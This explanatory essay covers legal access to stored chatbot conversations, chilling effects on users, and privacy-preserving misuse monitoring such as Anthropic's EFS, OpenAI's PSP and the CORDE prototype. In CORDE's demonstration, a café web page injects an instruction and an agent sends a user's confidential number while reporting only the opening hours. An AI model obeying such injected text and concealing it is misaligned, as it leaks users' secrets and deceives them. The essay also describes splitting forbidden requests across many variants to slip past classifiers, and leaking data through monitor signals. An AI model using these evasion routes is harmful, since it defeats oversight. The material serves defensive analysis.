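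From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to save newly deleted chats, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), to which the news organisations agreed. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. It also had to keep data from accounts that the *Times* had flagged, Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. A chat deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist, while one deleted that November is probably gone.

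The news organisations then wanted to examine conversations, and Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work, but Wang refused, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Conversations that didn't mention the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

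Wang relied on three safeguards, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The sample was much smaller than the full collection of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to de-identify it, and a protective order limited how the lawyers could use it. The 20 million logs in the sample are at most 0.2% of the full collection, but they still contain a great many people's conversations. Even with names removed, a chat may include enough detail to identify someone, for example if it mentions a rare illness, a small town and the user's job.

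In this dispute, a search by OpenAI would have been better for users' privacy, because the plaintiffs would have seen far fewer conversations. But it would also have let OpenAI, the defendant, choose which evidence the plaintiffs could see, and they had little reason to trust it to do that.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. Civil litigation has therefore reached far more conversations than any publicly known police request, though police normally want to identify the users.

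Another risk is that chats become public. OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge killer's chats sealed, partly by citing British Columbia's privacy law. CP24 reports that Judge Corley called the blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the messages. She also noted that nobody from British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in them. Courts may give less weight to a provider's arguments for its users' privacy if the users, or their families, don't appear in court.

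### Laws that require everyone's records to be kept

Unlike a preservation order, which comes from a particular case, a retention law makes companies keep records of all their customers in case the police need them later. The EU adopted such a law, the Data Retention Directive, in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where for between six months and two years, but it did not cover what people said.

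In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime. It also set no clear limits on who could use the records, didn't require a court or independent body to approve access, and didn't ensure that the data stayed in the EU.

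The court has since allowed narrower forms of retention. A series of rulings from 2016 onwards permits the following:

| Type of retention | When EU law may allow it |
|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | For a limited time, during a serious, genuine threat to national security |
| Data on particular groups or places | To fight serious crime, on objective grounds |
| Everyone's network (IP) addresses | For a limited time; since 2024, even for lesser offences under strict conditions |
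| Existing data on a suspect or others connected with a case | After an order to freeze them, to investigate serious crime |

Frequent use of the national security exception would undermine the rule, so the court requires independent review of whether the threat is real. The court allows broader retention of network addresses partly because police may have no other way to identify someone who commits a crime online.

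None of this gives governments an obvious way to make AI companies keep everyone's conversations. In 2014, the court did not find that the directive destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, because the directive did not cover the content of communications. A law covering the full text of chats would lack that defence. A rule requiring providers to keep a suspect's account after a specific request would be much easier to justify.

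### Requests from other countries

An investigation often involves a user in one country and a provider in another. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 settled one part of this problem, which is how to treat data stored abroad. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a company covered by the Stored Communications Act (SCA) must produce data it controls even if the data are stored outside the United States, so an American warrant can reach a conversation on a server in Dublin.

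OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company operating under Irish law (OpenAI, 2025). An American court could still ask whether the parent company controls the data. The GDPR generally doesn't recognise a foreign court's demand for personal data unless it is based on an international agreement, so a provider could face an American order to disclose a chat and a European objection to disclosing it.

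The CLOUD Act offers limited help when a US demand for data conflicts with another country's law. A provider has 14 days to challenge the demand if it reasonably believes that the user is neither American nor living in the United States, and that disclosure could break the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with the United States. The judge then weighs the interests of both countries. The provider must preserve the data during the dispute.

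These agreements also allow requests in the other direction. Under one in force since 2022, British authorities can send orders for data in serious criminal cases directly to American companies, as long as the orders don't target Americans or people in the United States. Without an agreement, police usually have to ask the other government for help, which can take months. A conversation kept for only 30 days would be deleted in that time unless someone asked the provider to preserve it.

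Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send orders for data directly to service providers operating in another. A provider normally has ten days to respond to a production order, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge or court must approve any order for content, and the suspected offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. It is debatable whether a chatbot qualifies, because people mainly use it to get answers, but saved history is now an important part of the product.

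In Britain, police can ask a judge for an order to produce stored material. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, require a telecommunications operator to keep communications data for up to 12 months. Communications data are records about communications, not their contents. The Act's broad definition of an operator may cover some AI services.

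Canadian police can demand that a company preserve data if they have reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and no judge has to approve the demand. To read the data, they generally need a production order from a judge or justice, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that an offence has occurred and that the data will provide evidence of it. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, argues that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms probably protects the contents of chats. The Supreme Court of Canada has found privacy interests in text messages and IP addresses, but Lee knows of no Canadian appeal court that has decided whether chatbot conversations are protected too.

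The length of a freeze varies considerably:

| Power | Judge needed? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| US preservation request | No | 90 days, renewable for another 90 |
| Canadian preservation demand | No | 21 days for a Canadian offence |
| EU preservation order | No, a prosecutor can issue it | 60 days, extendable by 30 |

All three are far less intrusive than keeping every user's chats for months, but they work only if investigators already know which account they want and act before the provider deletes its chats.

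### Whatever a provider keeps, others can ask for

Pfefferkorn summarises the main argument against keeping conversations as "if you keep it, they will come". A provider may store chats to catch scammers and people planning to kill, but the police or an opponent in a lawsuit can demand them for other reasons. Once investigators learn that a company holds useful data and responds to orders, more of them ask for it.

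The figures for OpenAI fit this pattern so far. According to Pfefferkorn, the company received 71 government requests for user data of any kind in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. OpenAI's *Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for content alone in the second half of 2025. That is still very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but geofence warrants to Google also started from a small number and passed 11,000 a year within four years.

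Future governments may also want the records for purposes that users and staff never expected. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion, gender-affirming care or a person's immigration status. A provider can challenge such a warrant but may lose.

Short retention windows and narrow orders limit the danger from most ordinary police requests. A warrant for one account over two months exposes very little of a provider's store, and a provider that deleted a chat last year can't produce it. These limits offer less protection against a civil court. In the *New York Times* case, a court order replaced a 30-day retention limit with an indefinite hold within a day for a very large number of users, though it exempted customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

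Safety records are a particular problem because providers often keep them longer than everything else. A provider's flagged chats and safety scores amount to a list of people whom software flagged as suspicious, and when the crime is rare, most of them are harmless. A detective or hostile lawyer who doesn't know the error rate could mistake an old flag for evidence of guilt.

Deleting everything quickly also causes harm, including to innocent people. Defendants may need stored records, as the defendant in the Snap case did. A chat log could show, for example, that a suspect was asking about smoke alarms because his own kept going off. Plaintiffs who accuse an AI company of negligence also need its records, but a company facing such lawsuits has an incentive to keep fewer of them.

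In July 2025, Google moved location histories from its central store to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. That protects everyone who happens to be near a crime scene, but a detective investigating the same Virginia robbery today could not use Google's location history to find the robber.

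## Do such searches deter people from lawful use?

*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* traces the theory of chilling effects to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who in 1978 described them as deterrence through fear, risk and uncertainty. For example, a novelist who wants to ask an AI how her villain could burn down a warehouse has done nothing wrong, but she may not trust a reviewer to see that. She could drop the question, ask it so vaguely that the answer is useless, or take it to another provider or a model on her own computer.

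Some users learn to reword messages that an AI system refuses. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) reports interviews with Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. They described intimate conversations that ended abruptly when the software rejected something they had typed. One said she had found ways to avoid the banned words. She could do this because the refusals showed her roughly what was not allowed.

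A retrospective search gives no such signal. The novelist gets her answer in January, but a nearby fire in March or a change in the provider's standard could make the same question look suspicious. To be safe under every future standard, she would have to avoid far more questions than today's standard requires.

People sometimes respond to this risk by removing old records. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong who deleted old posts and restricted or deleted their accounts after a new national security law.

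Searches of stored conversations can deter only people who know about them. Users encounter live monitoring directly, through refusals and bans, but most will learn about these searches only from the news. The chilling effect therefore probably depends more on publicity than on how many searches the provider runs.

### What people stopped looking up in 2013

The best-studied example began on 6 June 2013, when newspapers started publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about American surveillance. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the National Security Agency obtained data from companies including Google and Microsoft. The surveillance was already years old, so a sudden change in behaviour would have come from people learning about it. News that an AI provider searches old chats could change behaviour in the same way, though people may fear a spy agency more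 than a company's safety team.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US government list, including articles on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The 48 articles received about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney modelled monthly views as a steady trend that could jump in June 2013 and follow a different slope afterwards. An immediate chilling effect would appear as a drop in June 2013, and a lasting one as a weaker trend from then on.

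| Wikipedia articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | Yes |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | Just under 25% | Yes |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive | About 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security | About 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | About 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | About 15% | Yes |

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views, only 10 or 11 percentage points of the fall were specific to the terrorism articles. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that the study counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to phones. But that move was gradual and would not obviously affect articles about dirty bombs more than articles about bridges.

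The domestic security articles are a closer comparison, and their 19% fall in views is uncomfortably close to the 26% fall for the terrorism articles. However, when Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the previous month's, the gap widened, with falls of 7% for domestic security and 25% for terrorism.

The evidence of a lasting effect is weaker because it depends on excluding the Hamas article, whose views soared during the Gaza conflicts of 2012 and 2014. Growth of about 41,000 views a month turned into a decline of about 26,000 when that article was excluded, but the trend did not change significantly when it was included. Views of the terrorism articles also seem to have returned to roughly their earlier rate of growth by 2019, although the older data have gaps. Views of the equivalent articles in several other languages show no comparable fall.

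In the working paper *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) instead tracked Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries throughout 2013. They had nearly 6,000 people each rate how much trouble one term might cause. After the disclosures, Google's index of search volume fell by roughly 10% for the terms that raters thought most likely to cause trouble with the US government. They found no significant change when they repeated the analysis for June 2012, before the disclosures, so seasonal habits probably don't explain the drop.

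An earlier version put the fall in the United States at about 5%, according to Tucker's summary in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. People in other countries also searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder". That may be the most relevant result for chatbots, because someone with an eating disorder had no obvious reason to fear an American spy agency and may have gone without useful information.

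The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Google publishes relative search volumes, not counts. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, by Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, warns of substantial problems with the data's validity and reliability. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change small but definite, and called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration.

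Few people switched to a more private service. Traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew after the disclosures but was still only 0.4% of Google's at the end of 2013. Yet 17% of the Americans who had heard about the surveillance programmes told Pew Research Center (2015) that they had at least somewhat changed how they used search engines. Some may have exaggerated, or made changes too small to show up in the traffic figures.

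Neither the Wikipedia study nor the Google study had a true control group, because the news reached everybody at once. Still, a short-term chilling effect is the most likely explanation for at least part of the fall, given the timing and the concentration on sensitive subjects.

### Experiments on being watched

An experiment can isolate the cause by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes a study, published in 2016, in which Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State. Stoycheff reminded some of them about government monitoring and asked how willing they would be to respond to the post. *Mass Surveillance Has a "Chilling Effect" on Online Expression* (Fisher, 2016) reports that people who thought they had "nothing to hide" held back most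 when they believed their opinion was unpopular.

Those answers were stated intentions, and the participants were imagining an audience of other Facebook users. People don't expect other users to disagree with a question they type to Claude, so the result may not apply to private chats. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that people who approve of surveillance are unaffected by it.

Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. Over six weeks, they sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts and randomly chose which ones included a description of how companies and states collect data. The same person felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details after reading such a description than at other times.

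People who read more of these accounts in total were not reliably less comfortable than those who read fewer. The discomfort may have faded quickly, or random assignment may have given most people such similar totals that a difference would be hard to detect. The researchers measured comfort rather than behaviour, and an uncomfortable person may search anyway.

Several other studies found little or no deterrent effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment in which teaching 500 students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. Another study examined more than 7 million Facebook comments around the time of a German law against online hate speech and found little sign of self-censorship. A survey in Hong Kong found no direct effect of the security law on political expression, but opponents of the government feared the law more and protected their privacy more carefully.

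### What AI users believe and what they type

AI users already doubt that their conversations are private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. On average, respondents disagreed that their chats would stay private, and 82% considered conversations with chatbots sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions.

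These figures are compatible with a large chilling effect or none at all. The survey could reach only people who still used ChatGPT, so it missed anyone who had been deterred from using it altogether. People who still use it may also hold back some information. For example, a woman who tells it about her diabetes may not mention her drinking.

Many users probably don't know enough about chatbots to judge the risk. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) surveyed people who used ChatGPT at work, and they correctly judged only 36% of factual statements about it. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey about chatbots in group chats, in which many people underestimated what the bots could access, including deleted messages. Even well-informed users typically kept using the bots because they were useful.

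Some users take precautions. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a very small study of students, three students mentioned using temporary chats, two deleting their histories and two opting out of model training. These steps may protect them less than they expect, because OpenAI still stores temporary chats for a time and opting out of training does not exempt users from safety reviews.

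None of these studies compares what people typed before and after the 2025 preservation order, the Tumbler Ridge shooting or the police referrals of 2026. They also don't separate fear of a provider's own searches from fear of hackers, advertisers or the government. The evidence that such searches deter lawful use is therefore indirect. Total usage isn't enough to detect deterrence either, because people may stop having their most sensitive conversations on a service even as its overall use grows.

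### A study that would measure the effect

The preservation order exempted business and university users, so OpenAI could compare them with consumers by measuring the share of chats about health or law in each group before and after May 2025. If the share fell from 10% to 9% among consumers and stayed at 4% among exempt users, the estimated effect would be a fall of one percentage point. But the exempt users read the same news, and employees may avoid discussing their health on a work account anyway.

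A better test would be a randomised trial. A provider could show one group of users its normal interface and another a prominent notice that staff may search stored conversations. A third group could see the same notice with a plain explanation of when staff may do this and when they would call the police. All the notices would have to be true, so the company would treat every group the same way and only what users knew would differ. Software could then count how often each group raised sensitive topics, and a follow-up survey could show whether people who left had moved to another service.

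The trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of users normally ask about a sensitive topic each week, and the notice reduces this to 1.9%, a relative fall of 5%. Each group would need about 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.019 × 0.981) ÷ 0.001² users, or roughly 300,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A university could hardly recruit that many, but a large provider could run the trial on a tiny fraction of its users, although such companies also have the most to lose from the result.

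### People who need to ask for help

Fear of being reported could do the most harm to people whose questions sound alarming. A new mother may ask about unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby, which are common and usually harmless. A woman with a violent husband may ask what would happen to her if she killed him in self-defence. A man who hit a cyclist and drove away may ask how to turn himself in. In each case, the details that would help the chatbot answer well could also lead software to flag the conversation.

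There is some evidence that women seeking information about abortion have this fear. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that, after the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022, some participants worried that the government might obtain their conversations or that the chatbot might flag them. Participants still shared sensitive details, perhaps because a humanlike conversation created a false sense of intimacy. Some people may therefore go without help, and others may confide more than they would if they understood the risk.

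Observed behaviour also suggests a deterrent effect. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) summarises research which found that views of Wikipedia articles about period-tracking apps fell after the 2022 abortion decision. A woman could have recorded a missed period before her state banned abortion, when nobody had a reason to look for it. A stored chat carries the same risk of being searched after the law changes.

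A survey of 898 Swiss internet users by Daoust-Braun and colleagues gives no reason to assume that people in serious need will ask even if they are afraid to. Respondents who expected bad consequences from being online held back more, and this link was no weaker among those with a stronger need to search or communicate. The survey can't establish cause, and it asked about everyday activities, not emergencies.

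The case against reporting is that it drives away the people a provider most wants to reach. The woman arrested in Florida had reportedly used Claude like a diary. Someone else with violent thoughts who reads about her arrest may stop typing them into a chatbot, and then the chatbot can't suggest help and the provider gets no warning.

Therapists have faced this problem since the *Tarasoff* ruling. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states as they adopted laws on therapists' duty to warn, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous. The estimate is uncertain because the states also differed in other ways, and it may not apply to chatbots, which are a poor substitute for treatment. Still, it shows that a reporting rule could increase deaths even if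 some reports save lives.

A narrow rule, clearly explained, may reassure people more than silence would. In a 1997 trial, the physician Carol Ford and colleagues played 562 Californian high-school students a recording of a medical appointment. When the doctor in the recording promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would return to such a doctor. The figure was 62% when the doctor explained some exceptions, and 53% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality. These were only stated intentions, but they suggest that an honest, limited promise is better than none, even though the exceptions put some people off.

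In Tran and colleagues' survey of AI users, each participant judged 30 invented cases of someone sharing ChatGPT conversations. Asking for consent, anonymising the chats and removing personal details made the sharing more acceptable. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference, even when the purpose was fighting terrorism. A good cause therefore may not reassure a provider's users, though explaining the procedure in advance might. However, the survey was about sharing data with outsiders, and a search for a named suspect can't be anonymous.

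Users also have to believe that a company follows its own rule. OpenAI's published test of imminent and credible risk is fairly narrow, but a narrow rule won't reassure users if newspapers find that the company's staff report doubtful threats, as Anthropic's staff did in San Francisco. A mistaken report that sends police to an innocent person's home could undo years of explaining the rule to users.

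### Who bears the effect most

In Festic and colleagues' experiment, women, older people and those with less education felt less comfortable online overall. The researchers found no evidence that reminders of surveillance affected these groups more than others. An equal drop in comfort could still do more harm to people who were already hesitant.

The effect on lawful users depends largely on what else they can use. A law firm can negotiate zero data retention, but consumers can't, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Someone with technical skill and a good computer can run a private model. Someone who can't afford a therapist or a lawyer may have only a free chatbot, so they have the most to lose from not trusting it. Careful criminals can also switch to a private model, so publicity about searches may drive away some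 of the people the provider hopes to catch.

Switching does not guarantee privacy, because chats can also be found by searching a user's own devices. The Post found a dozen instances of chatbot transcripts in public court records over two years, and many had come from such searches. A handful of cases in its review involved reports by AI companies.

Even a small deterrent effect could involve many people. The hypothetical search described earlier covered 1 billion users and correctly flagged 900. If publicity about the search led one user in 1,000 to abandon a worthwhile question, a million people would go without an answer. Most of those questions would matter far less than a murder, but a few might concern chest pain or a violent partner.

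### A legal privilege for AI conversations

A legal privilege lets people keep certain confidential conversations, such as those with a lawyer, out of court. Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, during the dispute over the preservation order, and argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or doctor.

The strongest precedent is Jaffee v. Redmond (1996), in which the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege in federal courts for what patients tell their psychotherapists. The Court reasoned that patients would say less without the privilege, and that much of the evidence litigants wanted would therefore never exist. Searches of chatbot conversations may have a similar effect. If people stop typing confessions because prosecutors can read them, prosecutors gain little and users lose a place to ask for help.

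Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that people also take their troubles to their mothers, without any privilege. His objection has some force for chatbots, since nearly half of the users in Tran and colleagues' survey discussed their health even though they doubted their chats would stay private. Lawyers and therapists also have professional duties and can lose their licences, whereas a chatbot may give legal advice and then help with a phishing email, and a privilege for everything a person types would cover both.

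Courts have been slow to extend existing privileges to AI conversations. In United States v. Heppner (2026), a federal judge in New York held that lawyer-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to others, including government authorities. A provider that reserves a broad right to report its users may therefore also weaken their position in court.

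A privilege mainly limits what courts can demand and use as evidence, so it would not by itself stop a provider from searching conversations or reporting a user to the police. In September 2025, Altman wrote that under his version, automated systems would still monitor for serious misuse, and human reviewers might see the most critical cases, such as threats to someone's life. Such a privilege would therefore help someone worried about a spouse's divorce lawyer more than someone frightened by their own violent thoughts.

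A narrower law could protect conversations in which someone seeks medical, psychological or legal help, and restrict what the provider may volunteer to the police. It would need an exception for serious and imminent danger, as therapists' confidentiality has in many states. Courts would have to decide which parts of a chat qualified, perhaps by having a judge read them privately, so a user typing a question would not know whether it would be protected.

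## Can stored conversations be searched without staff reading them?

People might hold back less if software could search their conversations without any employee reading them. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such systems in 2026, but only for business customers. The announcements came after Anthropic began keeping data that those customers did not want kept.

### The dispute over 30 days

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers for 30 days when businesses use its most capable models, which it calls covered models. The rule first applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and now includes their 5.1 and 5.2 versions. It overrode existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Customers could keep ZDR on older models, and nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

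Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a reason that also applies to split activity: some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A classifier that judges each version separately might block 299 of them and let the last one through, without detecting that they all came from the same source.

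By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records every access, and the reviewers can't suppress entries. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a slightly looser deletion rule, in which 30 days is a minimum and anything under a safety investigation is an exception, whether or not software flagged it.

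Anthropic wrote in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success". Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the objections that followed. Many customers accepted the security argument but found it difficult to use a model that stored their data. A company that lets another firm hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Some industries also have strict rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so even a careful, well-trained Anthropic reviewer should not read it.

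Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on 1 September Anthropic announced safeguards that it said would protect privacy as effectively as zero data retention (ZDR) while still letting it police misuse. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default for covered models. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic's live classifiers still check these customers' traffic, and the company can withdraw the arrangement from any who misuse it.

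For these customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up the stored data it had called essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. It may think established businesses pose little risk, or it may not have wanted to lose them.

### Anthropic's design: the customer gets the flag

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of recent conversations. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. The software sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff read the conversations and decide what to do.

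Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find people to handle these alerts. If the software wrongly flagged one employee in 1,000 each week, a bank with 50,000 employees would have 50 weekly false alarms to review. But the bank's reviewers would probably clear them faster than Anthropic's, because they can find out which employees are paid to test the bank's defences.

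Customers can choose the storage, encryption keys and fully automated review separately, so a company could keep its own logs and still let Anthropic's staff review flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

Anthropic hoped to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026, but in late November it was still describing a phased roll-out. Organisations request access through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, which says that applying does not guarantee access.

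### OpenAI's design: the provider gets a signal

OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either could be an ordinary question from an engineer, but together they might suggest an attack. PSP's software checks related conversations together to find such patterns.

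The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's if encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that the company's systems can discard the data after analysis and keep only the signals.

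OpenAI published the white paper it had promised on 22 September. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, note that PSP limits what each review can reveal, but that the total revealed by many reviews is still an open problem. If a signal can have one of eight types and one of four severities, there are 32 possible signals, so each carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A thousand signals could carry 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 letters of text. A classifier working as intended would reveal far less, but someone who tampered with it could use the signals to leak part of a conversation.

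By early November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed ZDR with PSP as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. OpenAI can also move a particular customer to a version called Private Retention, which keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. Staff don't read these logs unless the law requires it. Under the stricter option described earlier, which OpenAI calls Safety Retention, staff can read flagged content.

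Even when the customer controls the keys, OpenAI's systems can unlock the text. OpenAI's set-up instructions for customer-managed keys require this, since a classifier can't analyse text it can't read. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the keys, but the customer still has to trust that the software doesn't show the decrypted text to anyone. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers this kind of system entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is verifying it, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

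### CORDE: a record before anything leaves

Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany built a research prototype, CORDE, that deals with part of this problem. It runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer sealed off by hardware so that even the machine's operator can't read its memory. Before sending a prompt, the user's software requests signed evidence of which program is running inside and compares it with the fingerprint of a version that the user or an auditor has checked. If the provider has substituted a program that copies prompts to its staff, the fingerprints won't match.

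By default, the user's text and anything derived from it, such as a summary or a safety flag, stay inside the sealed environment. Before sending any of it to the provider or anyone else, the program must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect. The log runs in a second sealed environment, and the program sends the data only after the log confirms the entry.

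The log numbers each user's entries in order, so the user can detect if the provider removes one. When the user asks for the entries, the log signs the latest number. If that number is 14 and the user receives only 13 entries, one is missing. The user's software also checks that the entries come from the same log the model writes to, because otherwise the provider could record disclosures in one log and show the user another.

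Shiina and colleagues demonstrated how a provider could investigate an incident under these rules. A user gave an AI agent a confidential reference number and told it not to share the number with external services. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the number to another address without mentioning it. The agent sent the number and replied with only the opening hours.

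The log contained the outgoing request, including the number. The user removed the number from a summary of the problem and sent the summary to the provider, which passed it to a second AI agent inside the sealed environment. This agent read the saved conversation and reported that the instruction had come from the web page, not the user. Its report left out the number. The system logged the report before the provider received it, so the user could see exactly what the provider had learned.

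The investigating agent left out the number because it was instructed to omit confidential details. CORDE would not have blocked a report that included the number, and the user would have found the mistake in the log only after the provider had received the report. The demonstration was also a single case with invented data, so it can't show how often an investigating agent would reveal too much.

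The logging itself costs very little. The researchers ran 723 tasks in which an agent repeatedly used outside services, with and without CORDE.

| | Without the log | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Tasks completed successfully | 96 | 96 |
| Requests to outside services per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Time spent logging per task | None | 0.80 seconds |

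Time increased by 0.44%. Both versions ran in sealed hardware, so this figure doesn't include any time added by the hardware protection. The researchers also compared all 13,402 outside requests with the log, and every one had a matching entry.

Users of CORDE still have to trust that the hardware works as its makers claim and that someone competent has checked the software. The researchers' automated checks don't cover some of that software, including the program that runs the model. The researchers also assume that the provider won't do anything users could detect. A dishonest provider could, for example, hide a secret in a harmless-looking report. The report would appear in the log, even if the user didn't recognise the secret. CORDE doesn't control what recipients do with data, and it doesn't guarantee that the log will survive. If too many of the log's servers fail at once, users may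 lose access to both the records and their saved conversations.

### A lead that arrives months later

Suppose the arson suspect typed his questions at work on 10 January, using his employer's account, and police arrested him on 11 March. The provider's options would depend on the system his employer used.

| System | What the provider could search on 11 March |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Probably nothing, unless software had flagged the chat |
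| EFS, with logs in the employer's cloud | Nothing of its own, though the employer may have the chat |
| PSP, with logs in the employer's cloud | At most an old signal, though the employer may have the chat |
| CORDE | The saved chat, through an investigating agent, if the provider still stores it |

Under EFS, customers keep logs under their own retention policies, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data*. A bank that keeps records for seven years might therefore have far more evidence than Anthropic's 30-day rule would have preserved. The police would have to ask the bank for it, as they would for its emails. Gogia describes OpenAI's approach similarly, saying that the customer keeps the case records and the provider has only the alert.

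These systems are much less useful if the provider wants to search past conversations. If OpenAI has kept only the signals from its old classifier and builds a better one in June, it can't run the new classifier on January's conversations. It would have to ask each customer to search their own logs, and a customer might refuse.

CORDE could handle a lead that arrives late better than EFS or PSP because an investigating agent can search an old conversation for a specific piece of information. In an arson case, the provider could ask whether the suspect had mentioned the warehouse before the fire. The agent could answer with a date and two sentences, leaving out unrelated details such as his divorce. However, Shiina and colleagues did not test anything like this, and an agent looking for evidence of arson could misread a joke as easily as a person could.

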